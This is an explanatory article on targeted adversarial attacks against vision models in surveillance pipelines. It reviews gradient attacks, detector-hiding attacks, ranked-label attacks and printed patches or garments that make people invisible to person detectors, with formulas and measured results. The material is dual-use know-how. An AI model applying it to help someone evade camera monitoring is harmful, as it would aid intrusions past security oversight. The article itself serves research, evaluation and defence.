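# Targeted adversarial attacks on vision systems and what they mean for AI-driven monitoring

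## How a camera system turns images into alerts, and what an attacker can aim at

A targeted adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes the software commit a specific error chosen by the attacker. The software may miss a person in plain view, report a car on an empty road, or put the wrong name to a face. An untargeted attack aims to cause any error at all. The difference matters for monitoring systems, which combine cameras with software that detects, tracks or identifies people and objects and raises alerts. An intruder who wants to cross a yard unseen gains nothing from random errors that prompt a guard to check the screen.

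These attacks are older than current vision models. In 2004 researchers were defeating spam filters by adding innocent words to junk mail, and around 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues computed such evasions from a model's own gradients, the slopes that show how its output responds to each input value. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues published their finding that image changes too small for a person to notice made deep neural networks give wrong labels, and that the same altered image often fooled several separately trained networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reduced the computation to a single step that took little computing power in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues showed that altered images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. In 2017 researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier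 labelled a rifle. By 2018 several groups had moved on from classifiers, which give a whole image one label or a ranked list of labels, to detectors, which draw boxes around objects.

### From a frame to an alert

Suppose a camera watches a storage yard that closes at night, and it records a frame of someone climbing the fence. At full-HD resolution, that frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers, three colour values for each of about two million pixels. The software usually shrinks the frame first, often to a few hundred pixels a side.

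The detector comes next. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its output, which has much the same form across the common model families. The detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and a probability for each class, such as person, dog or car. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the highest class probability. If a box on the climber has an objectness of 0.90 and a "person" probability of 0.91, its confidence is 0.82.

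The software filters the candidate boxes in two steps. It first discards every box whose confidence falls below the detection threshold, say 0.5. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so a routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and drops the others that overlap it heavily. This leaves a single box marked "person, 0.82".

Some systems raise an alert on that box alone, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reports that surveillance pipelines rarely stop there. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path and may gather evidence about identity over dozens of frames. If the operator uses face recognition, another model turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for other pictures of the same person, and the software compares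 it with the embeddings on a watchlist. The system then applies a rule to decide whether to raise an alert. In the yard, it raises one if a person is inside the fence for more than two seconds after closing time. A guard then looks at the clip and acts on it or dismisses it.

Human review at the end of this chain protects against false alarms far better than against misses. A guard can dismiss a clip of an empty yard in seconds. But if the detector misses the climber, the tracker receives no box, no rule fires, and the guard gets no clip to review, so only someone watching the live video would notice.

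### Two objectives and one step

An adversarial perturbation δ is the change an attacker makes to the original image x, so the software receives x + δ. Researchers who study digital attacks usually require that no pixel value change by more than a limit ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A larger ε raises the success rate but also makes the change easier to see, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. A patch instead changes only the pixels inside its outline, which may take any colour the attacker can print.

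Within the limit, the attacker looks for the δ that serves the goal best. The yardstick is the loss J, the same number that guides a model's training; it is small when the output agrees with a given label and large when it does not. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, define the two goals by their outcome. An untargeted example yields any label other than the true label y, while a targeted example yields one fixed false label t that the attacker picked beforehand. Written as objectives, with θ for the model's parameters, they differ by a label and a sign:

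| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) | minimise J(θ, x + δ, t) |
| Size limit | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |
| One gradient step | x′ ← x′ + α · sign(∇J(θ, x′, y)) | x′ ← x′ − α · sign(∇J(θ, x′, t)) |

Here x′ is the current altered image. The gradient ∇J contains a slope for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The attacker moves every pixel value by a small step α, either to raise the loss for the true answer (an untargeted attack) or to lower the loss for the chosen answer (a targeted attack). The attacker then resets any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid brightness range, to the nearest permitted value and repeats the process.

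*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as training in reverse. The attack adjusts the image and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights using fixed images. The experiments used ten steps and changed no pixel value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest model available, a weighted sum. Suppose a toy detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the climber z is 1.52, so the confidence is 0.82. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01. The attacker lowers every pixel value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every pixel value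 with a negative weight by the same amount, so that all 10,000 changes push the sum in one direction:

10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 3.14

The sum drops from 1.52 to −1.62, which lowers the confidence from 0.82 to about 0.165. With a threshold of 0.5, the system discards the box.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. If each pixel value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes would mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the sum would typically shift by 0.03, a hundredth as much. A detector can therefore tolerate a lot of camera grain and still fail against an adversarial pattern that is no stronger.

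Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments fit this account, though they allowed a far larger change to each pixel, up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after the images were altered with one gradient step. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real detectors are not weighted sums, and the linear account has only partly held up. Its central assumption is that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two images lie in different linear regions, with more non-linearity along the attack's direction than along a random one. The arithmetic shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it cannot predict how far a particular detector's score will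 fall, which has to be measured by running the attack.

### Four aims, and the number each must move

| Aim | Output that has to move | What the guard gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a person or object | confidence of every candidate box on it, to below the threshold | no alert |
| Invent an object | confidence of a box with nothing in it, to above the threshold | a false alert |
| Relabel an object | class probabilities, while the box and its objectness stay put | an alert of the wrong type, or none if the rule ignores the false class |
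| Substitute an identity | the embedding of a face, towards another person's | the wrong name |

Hiding a person is harder than it looks in the table, because many candidate boxes may cover the same person, and if the attacker suppresses only the most confident one, the next takes its place. Inventing an object requires only one box to score above the confidence threshold. Substituting an identity needs its own objectives because it works on distances between embeddings. Against a classifier, the attacker can also choose the order of the whole label list.

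Chow and colleagues built hiding, inventing and relabelling attacks from a detector's training loss, which has one term for objectness, one for the position of the box and one for the class. Their hiding attack changes the image in steps that lower the objectness loss for the answer "nothing here". Reversing the sign of those steps makes the detector report boxes all over the picture. For relabelling, they keep the correct boxes, assign a false class to each object they want to disguise, and change the image to lower the loss for that answer. In one demonstration, the detector labelled stop signs as umbrellas but still detected the person and the car in the same pictures.

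Chow and colleagues sharply reduced the detector's accuracy whether they hid, invented or relabelled objects. Researchers summarise a detector's accuracy as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. On one version of the detector YOLOv3, hiding objects cut the score from 83.4 to 0.3, and inventing them cut it to 1.4. Relabelling cut it to 1.7 or 4.6, depending on how the researchers chose the false class.

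Hiding an object counts as a targeted attack even though the attacker names no false label, because the attacker still chooses the output in advance. In *TOG*, that output is an empty list of detections. To hide one person in a crowd, the attacker would aim for the original list minus that person's entry. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) constructs its vanishing attack this way, by deleting the object's box and label from the target output that the attack optimizes towards.

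An untargeted attack doesn't let the attacker choose which error the detector makes. When Chow and colleagues ran theirs against one detector on four pictures, the detector found nothing in a picture of two cats and reported objects that weren't there in the other three. An intruder relying on this attack might well have set off the alarm three times out of four.

Papers use the terms "targeted" and "disappearance" differently. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, treat disappearance as a third kind of attack, separate from targeted and untargeted ones. *DETOUR* (2026), which deals with backdoors (flaws that an attacker plants during training), distinguishes "targeted disappearance", where every object of one class goes undetected, from "global disappearance", where all objects do.

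### What the attacker knows

The gradient step requires the model's internal parameters. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider this distinction too coarse and classify attackers by whether they have access to the parameters, the architecture alone, the scores the model returns for a submitted image, or only its final labels. They also consider whether the attacker knows the training data and the training method.

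*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that needs only a detector's scores, which are all that many real detectors give an outsider. A digital patch 60 pixels wide made the detector label a boat, previously detected with a confidence of 0.91, as a cat with a confidence of 0.92. A printed patch changed the label of a bicycle to motorbike, but the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.36. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would discard that detection, so the patch would have hidden the bicycle instead of relabelling it.

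Someone walking past a camera usually can't see the scores or labels its system produces, so they have to build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers to the one in the camera. This is easier if the vendor started from a public detector, as many do, since open-source networks are used in much of the market for cameras with built-in detection. If the models differ, the results are much weaker. Chow and colleagues tested untargeted perturbations on the YOLOv3 detector, which scored 83.4 on clean images. Perturbations built on the detector itself cut that score to 0.56. Those from two versions of SSD, a different detector family, cut it to about 56 and 57, those from a smaller YOLOv3 to 74.6, and those from Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages, only to 79.5. Sharing components did not guarantee transfer. Faster R-CNN and SSD used the same underlying image network, yet perturbations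 built on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's score only from 76.1 to 75.8.

Targeted attacks face a further difficulty, because a perturbation may cause errors in another detector without causing the intended one. In one of the team's examples, a perturbation meant to make all objects vanish disturbed another detector but did not have that effect. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents patches designed to work across detectors, but it also reports the lowest detector accuracy when the attacked detector has the same architecture as the one used to train the patch.

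Fenaux and Kerschbaum, however, conclude from a survey of attacks on image classifiers that an attacker without access to the model can make up for much of that disadvantage by knowing its training data or training process. Classifiers have no boxes to suppress, so this evidence does not refute the detector results. But a buyer should not rely on secret parameters as a defence when the training data are public.

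### From pixels to the street

The attacks described so far are digital. They edit the numbers that make up an image, so the attacker needs access to it after capture, through the camera's video stream or a stored file. A physical attack instead changes the scene, with a printed patch, a garment or a painted object. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system, but controls little beyond the object itself. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) states that adversarial patterns usually become less effective when moved from a digital image to the physical world, because of manufacturing, lighting and distance.

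Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to reduce that loss. They optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. At each step the computer draws a random set of views v, each with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, renders the pattern as it would appear in each, and takes the gradient step that helps on average:

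maximise the average over v of [ log P(t given v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label t in the rendered view. The second penalises visible difference d from the unaltered object, and λ sets the balance between them. The optimisation therefore favours patterns that work from most viewpoints over those that work from only one. Athalye and colleagues point out that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

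Researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso, the target, in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and was correct in 10. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so by that measure the success rates were 98% and 90%. The targeted rates were lower, at 82% and 59%, because only the chosen label counts.

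Yuan and Zhang have since tested which part of this method makes the patches effective. They reconstructed real scenes as 3D models, placed fixed patches in them and moved a virtual camera around. Patches optimised without simulated views had almost no effect away from the view they were built for. Nearly all of the improvement came from varying the geometry (rotation, perspective and scale), while patches optimised only against blur, or only against camera degradation, still had almost no effect. Widening the range of simulated views beyond a certain point gave no consistent gain.

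### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the chosen error. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the basic formula for classifiers, successful examples divided by all examples. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and as a success.

Models make mistakes without any attacker, so a careful measure of an attack's success excludes those mistakes. *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers target recognition in radar images, includes only items that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Yuan and Zhang use "attack gain", which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. If a camera already misses a third of the people at the far end of a car park, a hiding rate of 40% there is a gain of about 7 percentage points.

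Success is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier. Chow and colleagues use a separate formula for each aim. Hiding an object succeeds if no box of any class still sufficiently overlaps the object's original box. Inventing objects succeeds if the detector reports more detections than before, anywhere in the image. Relabelling succeeds if a box in the original place has the chosen false label. This last formula doesn't account for the fact that a detector may put two boxes on one object, one with the false label and one with the correct label. If a person is still labelled correctly in one of the boxes, an alert rule that looks for people would still fire. *BadDet+* (2026) raises the same objection to success rates in backdoor research.

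The reported success rate also depends on thresholds. In APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches that *DisPatch* (2025) uses for its tests, a false object counts once its confidence exceeds 0.3 and its box overlaps the patch by a tenth. An operator who sets the confidence threshold at 0.5 would not see some of those successes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) applies a stricter rule to hiding attacks, which fail if a predicted box overlaps the pedestrian even slightly. It then counts images rather than objects, on the grounds that a single undetected pedestrian is already dangerous.

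Even a well-defined rate is an average over viewpoints that somebody selected. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, among them road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 300 times. The patches produced the chosen false label in 45% of the photographs. Broken down by distance and viewing angle, the same photographs give this:

| Distance | 0–15° | 15–45° | 45° and more |
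|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| over 3 m | 25% | 20% | not reported |

The two figures for steep angles contradict each other, and seven objects are too few to explain why, so the table doesn't establish a general rule about angles. A single figure of 45% would have hidden this variation, including the drop beyond three metres, where most public cameras operate. A common laboratory shortcut, pasting a suitably distorted patch into a clean picture, predicted 60% success in the table cell where printed patches succeeded 0.2% of the time.

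The rate also doesn't show how well an attack works over time. If a hiding patch works in 95% of frames and its failures fall at random, the chance that the detector never catches the wearer over 60 frames (2.4 seconds at 25 frames a second) is 0.95 to the power of 60, or less than 5%. Real failures cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance of escaping detection may be a good deal higher. It also depends on whether the alert rule requires one detection or ten in a row. Dela Cruz and colleagues note in their review that an attack that suppresses a detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the identity over time, whereas a modest-looking attack that keeps corrupting identities can do more harm in operation.

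## Choosing a classifier's whole ranked answer

A classifier scores every label in its set and reports the one with the highest score. The labels ranked below it help show whether the answer makes sense. For a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, the network ViT-B ranks four other wading birds right after the correct label. If an ordinary targeted attack puts "mask" first and leaves the wading birds behind it, a program that compares the first label with the next few could flag the mismatch. An ordered top-K attack lets the attacker avoid this mismatch by choosing the first K labels and their order.

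Researchers at North Carolina State University have published two such attacks. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) forced ranked lists of up to 20 labels. Its successor, RisingAttacK, reached 30 (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors*). Both are white-box attacks that edit the pixels of a stored image.

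The 2023 paper illustrates the danger with a city that times its traffic lights by the types of vehicle its cameras report. An attacker could disguise private cars by making the classifier rank "commercial vehicle" first and "public transit" second. If "emergency vehicle" came first, the lights would change so much that operators would probably notice. The argument is plausible, but neither team tested whether software or a person would spot the tampering. Their experiments mostly used randomly drawn lists, such as sea cucumber, barrow and odometer for a picture of a lizard.

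### The order as a set of inequalities

Let s(j) be the score of label j, and let t₁ to t_K be the attacker's list. The attack succeeds if

s(t₁) > s(t₂) > … > s(t_K) > s(j) for every label j that is not on the list.

With 1,000 labels, this makes 999 inequalities. Each is one row of a matrix D, with +1 for the label that must score higher, −1 for the label that must score lower and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then looks for the smallest perturbation δ that satisfies D · s(x + δ) > 0 and keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

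A two-pixel image and three labels can illustrate how much more an attacker must change an image to force a longer ranked list. The scores start at 2.0 for car, 1.5 for person and 0 for tree. Raising pixel 1 by one unit raises the car score by one, raising pixel 2 by one unit raises the person score by one, and neither pixel affects the tree score. Each label must score at least 0.1 higher than the next. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the example ignores limits on brightness.

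| Wanted | Smallest change (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Size | New scores (car, person, tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| person first | −0.3, +0.3 | 0.42 | 1.7, 1.8, 0 |
| person, tree, car | −2.1, 0 | 2.1 | −0.1, 1.5, 0 |

To rank the person first, the attacker has to close a score gap of 0.5 and add the margin, and can split the change between both pixels. Producing the full ranking takes a perturbation about five times as large, because neither pixel can raise the tree's score, so the attacker has to lower the car's score below it.

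In this example, the scores are linear functions of the pixels, so the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a real network the relationship is nonlinear, and QuadAttacK and RisingAttacK differ mainly in where they treat it as linear.

### QuadAttacK works on the embedding

Earlier attacks combined the inequalities into a single loss and reduced it step by step. Paniagua and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with five labels, a target order of 2, 3, 1 and a current ranking of 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three chosen labels are already in the right order, so the attack only needs to move labels 4 and 5 below them. The older loss doesn't account for this, so the next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which has the right labels on top but in the wrong order.

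QuadAttacK keeps the inequalities as they are and applies them to the embedding z, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its scores. The final layer is a plain weighted sum, s = A·z + B, so the inequalities are linear in z even though they are far from linear in the pixels. At each step the attack finds the nearest embedding ẑ that would give the wanted order:

minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² subject to D · (A·ẑ + B) ≥ 0.2

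Minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers can solve exactly. The attack then takes one gradient step on the pixels to move the image's real embedding towards ẑ while keeping the perturbation small. It recomputes the embedding and repeats the process, usually 30 or 60 times.

This worked much better than the older losses. On the network DenseNet-121, with lists of ten labels and 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.6% of attempts, compared with 51.1% for the best earlier method, which failed completely at 15 and 20 labels. But a short move in the embedding can require a large change to the pixels, which the quadratic programme does not account for.

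### RisingAttacK works on the pixels

RisingAttacK solves its quadratic programme directly over the image's pixel values. It uses the Jacobian, a table with one row per label and one column per pixel value. Each entry measures how fast that label's score changes with that pixel value. The Jacobian predicts the new scores well when the changes are small, so the inequalities become approximately linear in the pixel values. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so with 1,000 labels the full table has about 150 million entries.

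Paniagua and colleagues shrink the problem and solve it in a loop:

1. They keep the rows for the K chosen labels and the 5K highest-scoring rivals, and combine all other labels into one row. For K = 30 this leaves 181 rows.
2. They subtract rows from each other according to the wanted order. Each new row describes how the gap between two labels responds to every pixel value. They call this table the adversarial Jacobian.
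3. They compute its right singular vectors. These are patterns of pixel change, all at right angles to each other, and each has a singular value that measures how strongly one unit of the pattern moves the gaps.
4. They look for the smallest mixture of these patterns that produces the order. Any change at right angles to all of them would leave the gaps as they are, to a first approximation, and would only make the perturbation larger. The search therefore has 180 unknowns instead of 150,528.
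5. They apply the mixture, cap the most extreme 0.5% of pixel changes, and compute a new Jacobian for the altered image.

Repeating a quadratic programme around each new image in this way is called sequential quadratic programming. Until the attack achieves the chosen order, it minimises the step from the current altered image, which helps it reach that order quickly. After that, it minimises the distance from the original image to shrink the perturbation.

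The two-pixel example shows what a singular vector does. Whether the person ranks first depends only on the gap between the two scores, the person's minus the car's. This gap falls by one for each unit added to pixel 1 and rises by one for each unit added to pixel 2. The matching singular vector lowers pixel 1 and raises pixel 2 equally, and its singular value is √2, about 1.41. The gap has to grow by 0.6, so the attacker needs 0.6 / 1.41 = 0.42 units of that pattern, as before.

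Step 4 of the printed derivation is flawed because it rotates the inequalities into the new coordinates as if they were equations, and rotation can change what an inequality requires. For the order person, tree, car, the printed formula gives a change of 2.1, 2.5 or zero, depending on which of several equally valid sets of singular vectors the software returns. The flaw weakens the paper's theoretical account more than its measurements, because the success rates count only images that the network ranked in the chosen order.

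Before RisingAttacK, *Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2018) used the singular vectors of a network's hidden layers to build a single perturbation from 64 images. The perturbation caused errors on more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images. Any error counted as a success in that attack, whereas RisingAttacK adds the attacker's ranking to the calculation.

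### Success rates and perturbation sizes

The 2025 experiments compared both attacks on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. ViT-B and DEiT-B are vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and relate the tiles to each other. The team chose 1,000 photographs, one per label, that all four networks classified correctly. It drew five random target lists for each of seven lengths from 1 to 30 and gave each attack 30 or 60 steps.

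The table gives results for 60 steps. Each cell has the success rate, followed by the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over the successful attacks and measured in brightness levels out of 255.

| Network | Attack | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | QuadAttacK | 100%, 2 | 99%, 15 | 83%, 28 | 21%, 34 |
| | RisingAttacK | 100%, 2 | 99%, 4 | 83%, 7 | 66%, 13 |
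| DenseNet-121 | QuadAttacK | 100%, 2 | 100%, 14 | 83%, 32 | 0% |
| | RisingAttacK | 100%, 2 | 100%, 6 | 98%, 12 | 41%, 27 |
| ViT-B | QuadAttacK | 100%, 2 | 91%, 10 | 78%, 21 | 33%, 26 |
| | RisingAttacK | 94%, 2 | 99%, 5 | 99%, 9 | 95%, 22 |
| DEiT-B | QuadAttacK | 100%, 2 | 98%, 9 | 96%, 19 | 6%, 25 |
| | RisingAttacK | 98%, 1 | 100%, 4 | 100%, 7 | 52%, 21 |

The two attacks are easiest to compare on ResNet-50 at 20 labels, where they succeeded equally often but RisingAttacK changed the image about a quarter as much. Researchers commonly treat changes below 8 levels as invisible, although the study did not test this with human viewers. RisingAttacK stayed under that limit up to 20 labels on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, 15 on ViT-B and 10 on DenseNet-121. At 30 labels, it needed more than 8 levels on every network.

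RisingAttacK can be less reliable than QuadAttacK. With five labels on ViT-B, it succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. The paper does not explain this dip. Its composite score still rates RisingAttacK 1.8 times better there, because the score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes, and RisingAttacK's successful perturbations were much smaller. An attacker who needs the attack to work would prefer QuadAttacK in this case. RisingAttacK's success also depends heavily on the number of steps. With 30 steps, its success rate on ResNet-50 at 20 labels fell from 83% to 7%.

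Success also depends on the particular list, which the averages don't show. On DEiT-B at 30 labels, RisingAttacK could force at least one of the five lists on 98.6% of the photographs, but all five on only 3.4%. At 20 labels, it could force all five on 98.5%. Unlikely labels were not the obstacle on DEiT-B, where success rose to 98.5% when the targets were the network's own 30 lowest-ranked labels. On ResNet-50, the same choice of targets lowered success to 53%.

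### The press release and the experiments

NC State announced RisingAttacK under the title *New Attack Can Make AI 'See' Whatever You Want*. The experiments come close to supporting that claim for a single label. With 60 steps, RisingAttacK forced a randomly chosen label in 94% to 100% of attempts, depending on the network. The DEiT-B result shows that the claim is too strong for long lists.

The release is also wrong about what the team attacked. It says the method works against all of the most widely used computer vision systems, and a later university article, NC State's *Rising to a New Challenge*, calls the four networks the most common AI vision systems "on the market". They are network designs with publicly available weights. A vendor may build a product on one of them, but the team did not attack any product. The release suggests that an attacker can influence the "top 20 or 30 targets"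 a system knows, such as a car, a pedestrian or a stop sign. In the paper, 20 and 30 are the lengths of the ranked list that the attack forces, and ImageNet-1k has no label for a pedestrian.

The release's main example is an AI that detects a car in one image and misses it in another that looks identical. The closest result in the paper is a classifier that ranks other labels above the correct one. Even then, a detector can still draw a box around the car. NC State's announcement of the earlier attack, *AI Networks Are More Vulnerable to Malicious Attacks Than Previously Thought*, used the example of stickers on a stop sign, but the QuadAttacK experiments involved no stickers, signs or cameras.

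The 2023 paper is more careful than the publicity. Paniagua and colleagues write that their perturbations do not transfer easily between networks, and that the need for full access makes the concern about misuse "less serious". The 2025 paper does not test transfer, but argues that white-box attacks can serve as a basis for black-box ones. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on BlackBox Models* gives this some support by combining singular vectors from a public substitute network with queries to a closed one. A passer-by could not make such queries to a street camera.

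To use either method against a street camera, an attacker would have to extend the objective to cover a detector's boxes and confidence scores. The attacker would also have to know the camera's model or have one similar enough for the attack to transfer. The perturbation covers the entire picture, including sky and road, so using it as it stands would mean altering every frame of the video stream in real time. At 25 frames a second, that leaves 0.04 seconds per frame. The fastest average in the 2025 paper, for one label and 30 steps, is 0.32 seconds per image. Forcing 30 labels with 60 steps took RisingAttacK between 17 and 43 seconds per image.

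A physical version would also have to withstand changes in distance, angle and lighting, and a long ranking would be especially hard to preserve. QuadAttacK notes that its attack often achieves the chosen order with only small gaps between consecutive scores, so a little blur or compression could change the order. Neither paper measures this. Controlling the whole ranking would also gain an attacker little in most monitoring systems, where the alert depends on one class and a threshold, and the lower ranks have no effect.

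The attacks are a more direct threat where software classifies stored images and uses the runner-up labels, for example to sort vehicle pictures for review. They are also useful for testing, and NC State has released the code for both attacks. But the 2025 paper overstates the official demand for such tests. It claims that security evaluations now recommend attacks on more than one label, citing a guideline from the US standards agency NIST. That guideline is about differential privacy (adding noise to protect the people in a data set), not attacks on image classifiers.

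### What the authors say about defence

Neither paper tests a defence. In 2023 Tianfu Wu, a co-author of both, said in the university's announcement that the group already had "some potential solutions" and that results were still to come. In 2025 he again described defences as the goal. The RisingAttacK paper briefly suggests finding the singular vectors with large singular values and making the network less sensitive in those directions, possibly by aiming adversarial training at them. The team leaves this to future work and asks readers to treat the attack as a tool for strengthening defences.

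The idea has a precedent in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), which adds a penalty on large Jacobian entries to the training loss. On images of handwritten digits, the average size of the Jacobian was 0.141 after adversarial training and 0.0315 after training with the penalty. In the two-pixel example, halving every response while keeping the scores the same would double the smallest successful change, from 0.42 to 0.85. However, the directions that RisingAttacK exploits depend on the image and the attacker's list, so hardening a network against a few of them would leave it vulnerable to others.

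## Printed patches that hide a person from a detector

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium hid people from a detector by having them hold a printed square, about 40 centimetres wide, in front of the body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, skin colour, size and posture, so the patch had to work on people whose appearance was not in the images used to optimise it. The researchers believed they were the first to attempt this kind of attack on a class that varies so much. Most later research on hiding people builds on their work or uses it for comparison.

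### The 2019 patch and its loss

The target was YOLOv2, a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attack was white-box. The team froze the network's weights and let an optimiser change only the patch, starting from random pixel values, to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Each optimisation step lowers the score of whichever candidate box currently scores highest, so successive steps lower the scores of all the boxes on a person.

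L_tv measures how rough the patch is. For each pixel, it squares the differences from the neighbours below and beside it, adds the squares and takes the square root, then sums the results over the patch. A speckled pattern therefore scores higher than a smooth one. Smoothness helps because a camera blurs away fine speckle.

L_nps, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour in the patch and the nearest colour an ordinary printer can produce. Without this term, the optimised patch could rely on colours that change in print. The team set the weights α and β by trial and error.

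The training pictures came from INRIA, a set of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. The researchers ran YOLOv2 on them and pasted the current patch at a fixed place in each box the detector drew around a person. They varied the patch's angle (by up to 20 degrees), size, brightness, contrast and noise, a simple form of optimisation over simulated views. Because the detector supplied the boxes, the method needed no human labels. Thys and colleagues point out that footage of a particular scene could therefore serve as training data, and presumably give a stronger patch for that scene, but they did not test this.

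They compared three versions of L_obj on INRIA's test pictures, at a detection threshold of 0.4:

| What the optimiser lowered | People still detected |
|---|---|
| nothing (no patch) | 100% |
| nothing (patch of random noise) | 87.1% |
| class probability of "person" | 77.6% |
| objectness × class probability | 39.3% |
| objectness | 26.5% |

The figure for the clean pictures is 100% because YOLOv2's own output on them served as the correct answer. A patch of random noise hid 13% of the people just by covering part of them. Optimising the patch accounts for the other 61 percentage points of the drop in detections.

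Lowering objectness worked much better than attacking the label because objectness limits the score of every class. The box around the climber in the storage yard had an objectness of 0.90 and a "person" probability of 0.91. YOLOv2's class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering "person" raises other classes. If "person" drops to 0.10 and "teddy bear" rises to 0.80, the box survives with a confidence of 0.72. If objectness drops to 0.30 instead, no label can score above 0.30 and the box disappears. A similar change of label happened in the experiment, where one patch trained on the product of the two scores came to look like a teddy bear and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch also transfers less well to detectors that have never learned the rival class.

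This is probably most of the explanation, but Thys and colleagues do not state whether they counted a box with the wrong label as a detection. If they did, their scoring favoured the objectness patch.

All the percentages come from patches pasted into pictures. The team tested the printed patch only by filming it, and reported that it seemed to work "quite well" if the person held it in the right position. The patch transferred poorly to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes early work on hiding people, in which researchers put no limits on how the patch looked and tested it mainly on YOLOv2.

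### From cardboard to clothing

A cardboard square only works while someone holds it towards the camera. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues moved the pattern to a T-shirt and simulated wrinkles during training with thin-plate splines, which bend a flat image smoothly. Zuxuan Wu and colleagues used the same idea that year for what they called an invisibility cloak. In 2022 Zhanhao Hu and colleagues covered whole garments with a repeating texture so that a camera would see a working piece of it from any side. Two groups had meanwhile tried to make patches that looked like ordinary pictures.

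Natural-looking patches usually come from a generative network trained on ordinary images, so the optimiser can choose only among images that the network can produce. In *DAP*, Guesmi and colleagues (2024) argue that this range is too narrow to include many patches that are effective, robust and inconspicuous at once.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) pasted each pattern into INRIA's test pictures at a fifth of the person's height. They then counted how many of 855 people the detector YOLOv5 stopped finding.

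| Pattern | People hidden |
|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 19.7% |
| T-shirt pattern (2020) | 14.6% |
| cloak pattern (2020) | 12.6% |
| repeating texture (2022) | 8.8% |
| natural-looking patches (2021, two methods) | 7.4% and 5.6% |
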